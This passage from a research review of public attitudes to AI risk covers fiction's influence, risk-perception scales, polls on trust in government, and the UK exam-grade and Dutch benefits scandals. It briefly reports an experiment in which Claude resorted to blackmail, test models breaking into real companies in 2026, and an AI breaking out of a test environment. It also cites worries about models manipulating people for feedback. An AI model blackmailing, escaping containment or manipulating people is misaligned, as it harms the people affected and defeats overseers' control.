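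This comparison is between ideas, some of which are nastier than others. "More powerful than us" also doesn't quite mean loss of control, because a powerful computer could still follow instructions.

Experiments are a better test of cause, and Young and Carpenter ran one with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They asked half of the sample which science fiction films and series they had seen, then asked about autonomous weapons. They asked the other half in the reverse order. Overall, the half asked about films first was no more opposed to the weapons, which suggests that thinking about the films did not make people more fearful. Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no difference to opposition either.

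The order did matter for the heaviest viewers, who opposed autonomous weapons more strongly when the film questions came first. Because the researchers varied the order, this is the best evidence that fiction can cause opposition to a real technology. But it applies to a small group of fans, and a person can oppose autonomous weapons without fearing a loss of control over them.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil, 2021) tested whether pictures affect support for AI, using a nationally representative sample. Some participants saw menacing AIs from films, some saw virtual assistants or personal robots, and some saw no picture. The pictures had no effect on whether people wanted to develop, fund or ban AI, but the wording of the accompanying text did.

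In the German-Austrian experiment with *Robot and Frank*, students who saw the robot film were no more willing overall to use a care robot than those who saw the other film. Appel and colleagues did find an indirect effect, in which students with a clearer idea of the robots felt the robots fitted better with their own lives and were then more willing to use them. They suggest that a clearer idea can also put people off, which might explain the small overall effect. With 56 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The film is also friendly, and the researchers accept that a story about dangerous technology might have had worse results.

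None of these experiments directly tests the boldest claim. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to watch a film in which humans lose control of AI, then measure that particular fear some weeks later. Even then, almost everyone already knows the plot, so one more film, or a picture of a robot with red eyes, may add very little to what people have absorbed since childhood. Researchers also can't recruit a comparable group who grew up without these stories. The negative results therefore count against the idea that a film reference frightens the public today, but they can't rule out a slow effect over decades. Bode (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, concludes that relatively little is known about whether stories about AI influence what the public thinks.

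### Warnings and real incidents

Carpenter had earlier argued that critics of the campaign against autonomous weapons reversed cause and effect. In Carpenter's view, people fear killer robots because the machines themselves are frightening, and campaigners voice a concern that already exists. The same argument now applies to AI more widely. On this view, it is a mistake to call the fear of losing control science fiction, because the people who build AI warn about it and test models broke into real companies in 2026.

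Old newspapers provide some support. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles published between 1986 and 2016. They paid online workers to label over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, with three workers per paragraph. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Still, there were two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones.

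The association between AI and the newspaper's keyword "science fiction" peaked in the early 1990s, well before the recent rise in talk about loss of control. To illustrate that rise, Fast and Horvitz quote a 2009 article about computer scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" by progress in their own field and were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control.

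This is weaker evidence against the influence of films than it appears. Fast and Horvitz defined loss of control with the examples of Skynet and the film *Ex Machina*, so some of the mentions they counted may have been about films. Paragraphs about AI in fiction also became more common over the thirty years. Loss of control came up only 231 times in that period, and one worker's vote was enough to count a paragraph. When the researchers checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. The counts also measure what journalists wrote, which isn't the same as what readers feared. To check whether the trend extended beyond the newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a program to detect the same concern in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 and found a similar rise.

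Familiarity with *The Terminator* also can't explain why general concern about AI jumped in Pew's surveys after ChatGPT came out, because people had known the film for almost forty years by then. The film could still have affected how people interpreted the new chatbots and the warnings about them.

The concern has also lasted. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compares American attitudes in 2024 and 2025 and finds no improvement, although more people were using AI. Participants worried most about unintended consequences. The researchers conclude that the negativity is "more than just a passing moral panic", but leave open whether media exposure causes it.

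Some people get their fear from arguments. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. Fear was concentrated in posts about autonomy, control and technical risk. In one post the paper summarises, a user worries that an advanced system trained on human feedback might manipulate people to get the feedback it wants. This worry is closer to a problem AI safety researchers discuss than to the plot of *The Terminator*. But members of these communities joined because they were already worried, so their posts can't show how common such reasoning is.

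Real warnings and fiction are hard to separate as sources of the fear. Researchers and company heads have seen the same films as everyone else. Cave and colleagues point out that British tabloids have often illustrated even harmless AI stories with the robot from *The Terminator*. Readers may therefore see a scientist's warning and a film image on the same page. No one has shown how much the 2026 break-ins added to the fear, either.

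Some scholars object to the films for a different reason. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews with 25 academics, who thought that extreme stories distract the public from what AI can do now. This could be true even if films frighten nobody, because people have limited attention. But the interviews record only what experts believe about the public, and they took place in 2020, when an AI system breaking out of a test environment was still hypothetical.

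Where a fear comes from also doesn't settle whether it is justified. Asteroid impacts are a real risk, even to someone who first heard of them in a film. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that fiction may even make people take AI too lightly, because people dismiss a real concern when it sounds like a film plot. They infer this from their interviews and did not measure it, but it fits with how the students tended to place the worst outcomes a century or two away.

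Correcting the film image might therefore do little about the fear. According to FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), two plain definitions of AI helped people understand that it detects patterns in data, and made them focus less on AI as sentient or conscious. But a system doesn't have to be conscious to act against people's wishes, so learning that AI detects patterns gives people no obvious reason to worry less.

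Many of the British respondents were also preoccupied with their own lack of influence, which had little to do with films. About 62% disagreed that they could affect how AI develops, regardless of which of the eight ideas they had heard of. They explained that companies would go ahead anyway, that politicians never listen, or that nobody would ask them. "Our governments are too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence," one wrote. That respondent seems to have both feared the technology and expected the government to fail to control it.

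## Do the two fears work differently in people's minds?

Experiments suggest that fears of catastrophe and worries about everyday harms are partly separate, and that raising the first doesn't reliably lower the second. There is much less evidence on whether they lead people to want different responses, such as a halt to AI development to prevent catastrophe and a new law to address everyday harms.

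The main experiments compare existential risks with "immediate" harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. An immediate harm isn't the same as a policy failure. A worker can lose a job to AI even if the rules are sound and the regulators are competent, and a policy failure can end in catastrophe, for example if nobody inspects a dangerous laboratory. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on the fear of policy failure.

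### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s, the American psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues began studying why people worry much more about some hazards than others. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* explains that they asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine scales, including whether people take on the risk voluntarily, how soon it does harm, how well the people exposed and scientists understand it, how much control people have over it and how new it is. People also rated whether the risk kills one person at a time or many at once, whether they can think about it calmly or dread it, and how severe the consequences are.

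Many of these ratings rise and fall together. For instance, people usually dread hazards that seem uncontrollable. Researchers therefore use factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces many related scales to a few underlying factors. According to *Effect of social media use on food safety risk perception*, the factor called "dread risk" combines perceived lack of control, dread and fatal consequences, while "unknown risk" combines newness, poor scientific knowledge and delayed effects. A third factor, the number of people exposed, has appeared repeatedly.

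Participants in the early research rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of the scale for every undesirable characteristic. They found X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, more familiar and dreaded them much less.

Dread is also separate from how likely people think an event is. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of nuclear war, which people dread a great deal but consider fairly improbable. Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* (1987) that regulators need to understand such judgements, because well-meant policies may otherwise be ineffective.

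### Where the two fears would fall on these scales

The table places loss of control and a typical policy failure on six of the scales. In the policy failure, a benefits office lets a faulty scoring system cut off payments. Nearly all the placements are inferred from what the two events involve.

| Scale | Loss of control | Faulty benefits system | Measured for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Little or none, by definition | Some, through appeals, courts and new laws | No, inferred |
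| One at a time or many at once | Possibly everyone at once | One household at a time | No, inferred |
| Severity | Human extinction at worst | Serious, but rarely fatal | Partly, for existential and immediate risks |
| Newness | New | Old, since offices made such mistakes before computers | No, inferred |
| Scientific knowledge | Experts disagree | Fairly well understood | No, inferred |
| Voluntariness | Involuntary | Mostly involuntary | No, inferred |

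On this reading, loss of control resembles nuclear power, and the faulty benefits system resembles the familiar hazards that people live with. But other policy failures would score differently, because the term refers to the cause of a harm and the scales describe the hazard itself. A nuclear meltdown that happens because inspectors never visited the plant is a policy failure, and people will still dread it.

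*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* presents the Basel Risk Norms, in which people rated 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence, on nine such scales. They rated AI as a whole, so the ratings can't separate the two fears.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked about specific futures instead. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. 1,100 Germans each rated a random 15 for likelihood, risk to themselves, usefulness and overall value, but not for dread or unfamiliarity. The table shows the public's average ratings on scales from −100 to +100.

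| "In 10 years, AI …" | Likelihood | Personal risk | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is misused by criminals" | +68 | +68 | −66 |
| "supervises our private life" | +56 | +67 | −51 |
| "makes political decisions" | −17 | +63 | −50 |
| "decides on hiring, promotions, and terminations" | +25 | +58 | −46 |
| "can no longer be controlled by humans" | +18 | +57 | −46 |
| "destroys humanity" | −20 | +42 | −43 |
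| "decides who gets an important financial loan" | +36 | +42 | −33 |

Loss of control ranked eighth of the 71 statements for personal risk. Several that ranked higher, such as those about surveillance and hiring, describe AI doing what some person or institution wants. They aren't policy failures as they stand, but they show that AI under human control can worry people as much as losing control of it.

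As with nuclear war, people's sense of risk didn't simply follow likelihood. They thought AI was unlikely to make political decisions, but rated this among the riskiest outcomes. Across all 71 statements, their ratings of likelihood and risk had no clear relationship.

Small differences in the table mean little, because only about 230 people rated each statement. Some answers also look careless. The public gave the destruction of humanity an average usefulness score of −29, where −100 is the worst possible, while 119 academic AI experts gave it −76.

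### What scales of AI fear measure

Questionnaires designed specifically to measure fear of AI also tend to combine different worries. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, criticise an earlier four-item American scale. One item is about robots that make their own decisions and another is about robots that replace workers, so a person who fears a robot uprising and a person who fears unemployment could get the same score.

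Kieslich and colleagues instead asked 891 Germans about AI in lending, recruitment and medicine, with separate questions for AI that recognises patterns, makes predictions, gives recommendations or takes decisions. People felt more threatened by more autonomous AI. In medicine, they saw little threat in AI that diagnosed an illness or recommended a therapy, but were more apprehensive about AI that chose the treatment on its own. The Rutgers survey found the same worry among Americans. Fear about control can therefore arise in ordinary settings, without anyone imagining a system that escapes.

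Another questionnaire, in *Suspicious of AI?*, measures "lack of control" by asking whether AI makes it impossible for people to influence important areas of their lives, such as work or family. The question is about personal control rather than losing control of AI.

Fears about AI in particular jobs may have another source. Dong, Conway and their colleagues surveyed 10,000 people in 20 countries about six occupations, including doctors, judges and care workers. They could predict differences in fear between countries from the qualities people thought a job required and how far they thought AI could have them. On this account, a person may object to an AI judge because it seems unsuited to judging, even if people can switch it off at any time.

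Kieslich and colleagues also distinguish between a threat and the fear it causes. They draw on a theory from health communication, in which people become afraid when a threat seems serious and they see no good way to cope with it. If they do see a way, they are more likely to look for information or act against the danger. For AI, this would mean that loss of control causes more fear and policy failure prompts more action, since people can respond to policy failure by voting, suing or complaining. But tests of the theory haven't clearly confirmed it, and the survey didn't compare these two fears.

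### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms?

Critics often argue that talk about extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. If they are right, a person who becomes more afraid of catastrophe will care less about present harms such as biased algorithms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

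In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductory texts about existential risks, another read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be "capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed likelihood with severity, so in the later experiments they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be.

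Ratings of existential and immediate risks formed separate factors. Roughly, people who rated one existential risk highly tended to rate other existential risks highly too, more so than immediate ones. Slovic's factors instead show which hazards people see as alike. A person can still have both worries, and so score high on both factors.

Participants in the third experiment thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated their impact about equally, which is surprising if people dread catastrophe more than ordinary harm. One possible reason is that "significant" is a weak word, since a benefit can also be significant. Another is that people rated immediate risks so high that the ten-point scale left little room to rate existential ones higher.

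The next table gives the effects of reading the existential headlines, compared with reading none.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
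| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when the value is below 0.05. But Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and even if all of them were false, we would expect three or four to pass that test by luck. Adjusted p-values correct for this by setting a stricter standard. For example, the apparent rise in the likelihood of immediate risks has a p-value of 0.03 but an adjusted value of 0.37, so it could easily be chance.

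The existential headlines clearly made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The effect was less certain on the ten-point scale.

The only sign of distraction is in the second experiment, where the perceived impact of immediate risks fell by 0.42. After adjustment, that fall is just short of statistical significance, and it didn't recur in the third experiment, which was larger and in which each participant rated every statement instead of one per category. In the first experiment, by contrast, existential headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. According to the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, Gilardi concluded that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

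These results count against the idea that one fear pushes out the other, at least when people read a few headlines once. They don't show what happens after years of such headlines. Critics also worry that legislators and journalists, who have limited time, will be distracted from present harms even if they remain just as concerned about them.

### A warning text and human-like wording

Some people think the public fears losing control of AI partly because journalists and companies describe it as if it were human. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested how such wording affects 815 Americans without a background in computer science. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

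Four groups read neutral explanations of either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems used by companies such as Netflix. Half of these participants read versions that described the systems in human terms, for example by saying that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The other half read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group, of 97 people, read a "Doomsday" packet of extracts about catastrophic AI risks, including an interview with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and a report of an experiment in which Claude resorted to blackmail.

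Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. A factor of 10 means the data are ten times more probable if there is an effect than if there isn't. The researchers treat anything between one third and 3 as inconclusive.

Human-like wording barely changed people's views. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes. For fear of losing control, the data were about seven times more probable if the wording made no difference than if it did.

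The warning text did change some views. People who read it rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower than they had before, on a five-point scale (Bayes factor 147,324). Their confidence in safety testing was also 0.32 points lower (Bayes factor 37). The warning didn't seem to affect their views on AI replacing human work, so it didn't make them gloomier about everything.

Safety testing is one of the main safeguards that AI laws rely on, so the drop in confidence in it may mean that reading about a catastrophe makes people doubt that ordinary rules can prevent one. But the questions were about what testing can achieve, and a person could trust a test while doubting that any regulator will require it.

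The official result for loss of control is inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 0.68 and a p-value of 0.092. The average score fell slightly after people read the warning, from 3.21 to 3.07, but the researchers asked different questions before and after. The first set included whether AI can influence people's opinions, and the second included whether humans might become unable to turn advanced AI off. Scores fell in every group, probably because the second set was harder to agree with.

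Comparing the groups avoids this problem. All five began with nearly the same score, between 3.17 and 3.23. Afterwards the group that had read the warning averaged 3.07, while the others averaged between 2.44 and 2.88. So the warning probably left people about 0.4 points more worried about loss of control than a neutral text would have. Hou and colleagues didn't test this difference. The groups also may not be fully comparable, because the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, which removed 3% of the warning group and up to 19% of each of the others.

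Among people who read the neutral texts, those who read about language models also ended with higher scores (2.81 and 2.88) than those who read about recommendation systems (2.44 and 2.49). One of the articles about language models stressed that nobody knows exactly how the models work. The higher scores fit Slovic's idea that people worry more about hazards that science doesn't understand, although the texts differed in many other ways.

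### Do the two fears lead to different demands?

Pollsters have asked Americans whether they would stop AI development or slow it down, but the published results don't show whether the people who want to stop it are the ones who fear loss of control.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to connecting fears with demands. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

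People chose proposals that put safety first more often than those that put innovation first, by 12 percentage points. This preference was stronger among people who thought AI was risky, thought its effects on society were unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally. Unpredictability is close to Slovic's "unknown risk". But the survey didn't establish which danger people had in mind when they called AI risky. No proposal would have halted development, so someone who wanted a complete stop could only choose the safer of two regulations.

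The survey offers limited evidence that the type of danger affects whom people want in charge. Participants judged proposals for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and the introduction to each topic described its benefits and risks. The preference for safety was about equally strong in all three. People preferred government authority to self-regulation by firms in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference in the workplace. Support for international rules was strongest for warfare, the area the researchers associate with concern about losing human control. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest the simpler explanation that military AI affects other countries.

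People can also respond very differently to banning AI than to regulating it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked several hundred members of the public about AI that might have feelings or experiences of its own. On a scale from −2 to +2, average support was −0.13 for a ban (with opinions widely spread), +0.81 for passing regulation now, and +1.43 for making developers introduce safeguards now. These figures don't directly measure fears of losing control or of policy failure, but they suggest that a survey offering only "more regulation" or "less regulation" would miss disagreement about bans.

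People who see benefits in AI may want rules just as much as people who don't. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in 2021 about six uses of AI, from medical diagnosis to weapons. Those who expected benefits were more supportive of using AI, but expecting benefits had no such influence on support for governing it. The researchers' statistical model assumes that expecting benefits leads to support rather than the reverse, and the survey predates ChatGPT. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that everyone who demands strict rules would prefer AI not to exist.

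A direct test would randomly assign people to read about one of two AI accidents with the same number of victims. In one, engineers can't stop the system. In the other, the system follows its operator's instructions, but an inspector ignores a warning. Participants would rate the accident on Slovic's scales and then choose between measures such as a halt to development, compulsory off switches, more inspectors and tougher penalties. Keeping the number equal matters because, in most existing studies, the catastrophe is both harder to control and far larger than the everyday harm, so researchers can't tell which difference people are reacting to.

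## Whom do people hold responsible when the governing of AI fails?

Most Americans expect their government to fall short in governing AI, and most distrust the heads of the companies that build it. After two public systems for judging people went badly wrong in Britain and the Netherlands, most of the blame fell on ministers and officials, although one prime minister blamed the software.

### Low expectations of governments and companies

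In May 2026, two-thirds of US adults thought government policy certainly or probably would not make sure AI is used in appropriate ways, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Few polls come closer to measuring an expectation of policy failure. But "appropriate" can mean many things, and people can expect a government to fail without fearing the result.

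Doubts about government policy varied widely by party. In tables from CBS News (2026), 80% of Democrats and 76% of independents doubted it, compared with 47% of Republicans. A Republican was president at the time, so some of the gap probably reflects who was in power rather than opinions of AI rules.

Dissatisfaction has grown a little. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 74% of Americans thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. The share who thought the people leading AI development don't represent their interests rose more, from 37% to 47%, mainly because fewer people said they didn't know enough to judge. In both years, only 5% felt represented.

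Trust in company leaders is no higher. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none. In the May CBS News poll, 78% thought AI companies were promoting AI to give themselves more power, and 71% thought they were doing it to advance science and medicine, so many people evidently believe both.

A voter who wants to punish the government over AI has no obvious party to vote for instead. Labow reports that 39% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with it.

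The British figures are similar. In polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and data, 59% did not trust the government and 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest, according to a summary on the blog Mr Branding (2025). The consultancy EY (2026) found that 43% of Britons trust companies to manage AI-related data and 41% trust governments. Only 37% of Britons trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data, compared with an average of 47% across 32 countries, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026).

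People who distrust the government still seem willing to support more regulation of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute also found that 89% of the British public supported an independent AI regulator with powers of enforcement, as reported in TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find*. The word "independent" may explain much of this support. Americans, too, overwhelmingly back *independent* safety standards. Many people seem to want someone other than ministers or companies to check on AI, though appealing words in a poll question also tend to raise support.

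### The British exam grades of 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, told Ofqual, England's exams regulator, to have grades awarded anyway and to keep their national spread close to that of earlier years.

Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For most classes, Ofqual's formula used the rankings but not the teachers' grades. It took the school's results in that subject over the previous few years, adjusted them for how well that year's pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in order of rank. If nobody at a school had recently got the top grade in physics, the top-ranked physics pupil was unlikely to get it. Pupils in very small classes received their teachers' grades, which helped private schools because they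 teach more small classes.

A-levels are the exams that decide university entry in England. On 13 August, the formula put nearly 40% of A-level grades below the teachers' grades, and many pupils lost university places. Four days later the government gave in and awarded pupils the higher of the teacher's grade and the formula's. Some had already lost their first-choice place, and the new grades were far more generous than in a normal year.

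The formula wasn't AI in the current sense, and it did roughly what the minister had asked. In the terms used earlier, the failure was a bad rule rather than a loss of control, because Williamson and Ofqual put the national spread of grades ahead of fairness to each pupil. They also offered pupils only narrow grounds for appeal.

Pupils protested outside the education ministry, chanting obscenities about the algorithm. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told a school audience that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned, and the government removed the ministry's most senior civil servant. Williamson, who had set the aim, kept his job for another year.

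There is little good evidence on trust. A few weeks after the exam results, BCS, the British professional body for computing, published a poll in which 53% of adults had no faith in any organisation to use algorithms when making judgements about them. Without a comparable figure from before the summer, we can't tell how much the exams contributed to this distrust.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

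The Dutch case did far more damage. The Netherlands pays working parents an allowance towards childcare, and its tax authority checks the claims. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score claims for the risk of error or fraud. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed the high-scoring claims but, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), was not told why they had scored high.

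Under a separate rule, even a small error could cost parents the whole year's allowance. If they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority demanded all of it back, often tens of thousands of euros. It also refused payment plans to many parents it accused of acting deliberately. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Tens of thousands of families got into debt, and some lost their homes.

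It isn't clear how much of this was due to the model. Many of the families came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childcare agency, and the officials didn't need an algorithm to do that. The model made things worse by directing suspicion at foreigners, but even with a perfectly fair model, people would have faced a system that punished a missing receipt like fraud. The policy failure also involved all three branches of government. Parliament had passed a harsh law, officials applied it in the harshest way, and the courts that should have corrected them didn't.

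In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee published a report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that divided the blame among ministers, the tax authority, parliament itself and the judges. A junior finance minister had resigned a year earlier. In January 2021 the leader of the Labour Party, a former social affairs minister, stepped down, and Mark Rutte's whole government resigned the next day.

The state cancelled debts and offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, although many waited years for a full settlement. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority for using nationality in a discriminatory way.

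Voters were less severe than the committee. Two months after Rutte's government fell, his party came first in the general election, and he went on to lead the next government. Dutch trust in politics dropped sharply over the following two years, but the country also went through lockdowns and record-long coalition talks in that period, and nobody can say how much of the drop the scandal caused.

In both countries people could work out who had made the decisions, which fits the earlier point that blame is easier to place for a policy failure than for a loss of control. The British took a few days and the Dutch several years, probably because every pupil in England got a result on the same morning, while each Dutch family got its own letter and many thought they were the only ones.

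### Does one failure discredit other systems?

After a scandal like these, people may come to expect the same from other agencies that use algorithms. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. Participants typically read a short account of a public agency's mistake, which was attributed to an algorithm for some and to a person for others. They then rated how likely a *different* algorithm, or a different person, was to make such a mistake elsewhere.

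One of the stories was about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. In reality, an algorithm had calculated her hours. The table gives average ratings from five of the studies, on a scale from 1 (a mistake is unlikely) to 7 (a mistake is likely).

| Mistake participants read about | Participants | Another algorithm | Another person |
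|---|---|---|---|
| Disability care hours | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Welfare payments | 300, representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| False accusations of benefit fraud | 202 people in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| Disability benefits | 304 online workers | 5.39 (4.30 if a person makes the final decision) | 4.60 |

The gap was about half a point or a little more, and it was no smaller among people who work in technology. Participants thought algorithms in different agencies were more alike than people doing the same job, and Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to this belief. In a further study, the gap almost disappeared among participants who were told that states buy their algorithms from different contractors and that these have very little in common.

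It also disappeared when participants read that a person would make the final decision with an algorithm's help. This fits the wish for human oversight found in many polls, but it doesn't show that oversight works. Dutch officials reviewed the high-risk claims, and this did not prevent the failure there.

One weakness of the studies is that every group that rated an algorithm had first read about a mistake, so some of the gap may reflect a low opinion of algorithms that participants already held. Results from one study suggest this. After reading that an algorithm had failed elsewhere, participants rated their trust in a police department that used a similar algorithm to prevent child abuse at 2.52 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.02 for a department that employed a person after a person had failed. The expectation of a repeat failure accounted for only about a quarter of that difference,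 and much of the rest could be dislike of using an algorithm for this work.

Failures may also keep people from claiming help they need. Participants who read about an algorithm's mistake were less willing to apply for disability benefits, family support or consumer protection if their own state used an algorithm for that service. The study measured stated intentions, and people who badly need money might apply anyway.

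Longoni and colleagues told 299 people about wrongly calculated unemployment benefits and asked who had really made the decisions, on a scale from 1 (algorithms) to 7 (people). The average answer was 5.97 when participants were told a company was at fault and 1.26 when they were told an algorithm was. Participants hardly considered that someone must have bought the algorithm, set it up and failed to check it. The researchers also cite earlier experiments in which people were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible, and judged a company less harshly when its algorithm had done the harm.

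If that holds outside experiments, a minister who blames "a mutant algorithm" may escape some anger, while agencies whose systems work well lose some trust. Nobody seems to have tested both effects together. In Britain, the phrase did not stop newspapers and opposition politicians from blaming the minister.

### Who gets asked beforehand

People who had a say in a government's plans might hold it less responsible if those plans failed. In Britain, 52% think the government should consult the public before it introduces AI in public services, and only one in five would leave the decision to experts, according to Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025).

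In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied three governments that asked the public about AI. They looked at who answered, what help people received, and whether each government showed that it had used the replies.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models whose inner workings anyone can download | A national plan for ethical AI |
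| Time to respond | About nine weeks in 2023 | About five weeks in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 |
| Written responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of published responses) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |
| What the government did next | Published a response and set up a temporary expert group | Published a report that did not show how comments had influenced it | Published the final plan six days later, largely unchanged |

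The obstacles to responding were often mundane. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia's ministry didn't attach the draft plan to its call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. Australia made the most effort, holding a virtual town hall for 345 people and a series of round tables. Its consultation coincided with the official report on Robodebt, a scheme that had unlawfully used automated calculations to reclaim welfare payments. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made Australians more eager to respond.

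They conclude that none of the three governments was really responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, which linked particular concerns to particular measures. Colombia's ministry also told them it had analysed the comments and worked them into the plan, although the published text gave little sign of this. The low number of responses matters less than the paper suggests, since a few hundred people chosen at random would represent a country better than many thousands of volunteers. The main problem is that most people who respond already follow the subject.

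Aaronson and Moreno also argue that consultations like these are unlikely to build trust, but they didn't measure trust before or after. Their best evidence is a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which only 32% of people on average thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. With expectations that low, a consultation that visibly changes nothing may confirm people's doubts.

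### Is the fear of losing control partly distrust of those in charge?

Some people who say they fear losing control of AI may mean that they don't trust the people who run it. The British respondent who complained of weak governments and "maniacs" building AI seems to be an example. If this is common, better technical safeguards would calm fewer people than a change in who is in charge.

The most relevant experiment is by Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*. They treat a government's use of AI as a form of delegation, which can go wrong because nobody can follow how the system decides, because the state comes to depend on it, or because citizens can't challenge the result, as happened to the Dutch parents. They showed 1,198 people in Britain three short descriptions each, about tax, welfare and bail. In some, officials did the work. In others,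 AI did routine parts of it, with clear benefits, and some of these added a paragraph about one of the three problems.

After each description, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the government and how strongly they felt that control was slipping away, for instance because "anonymous forces" were making the decisions that affected their lives.

When AI brought only benefits, trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but people's sense of losing control also rose, by 0.36 points from 4.14. If that sense were just another form of distrust, it should have fallen. People can apparently think better of their government for using AI and still feel less in control.

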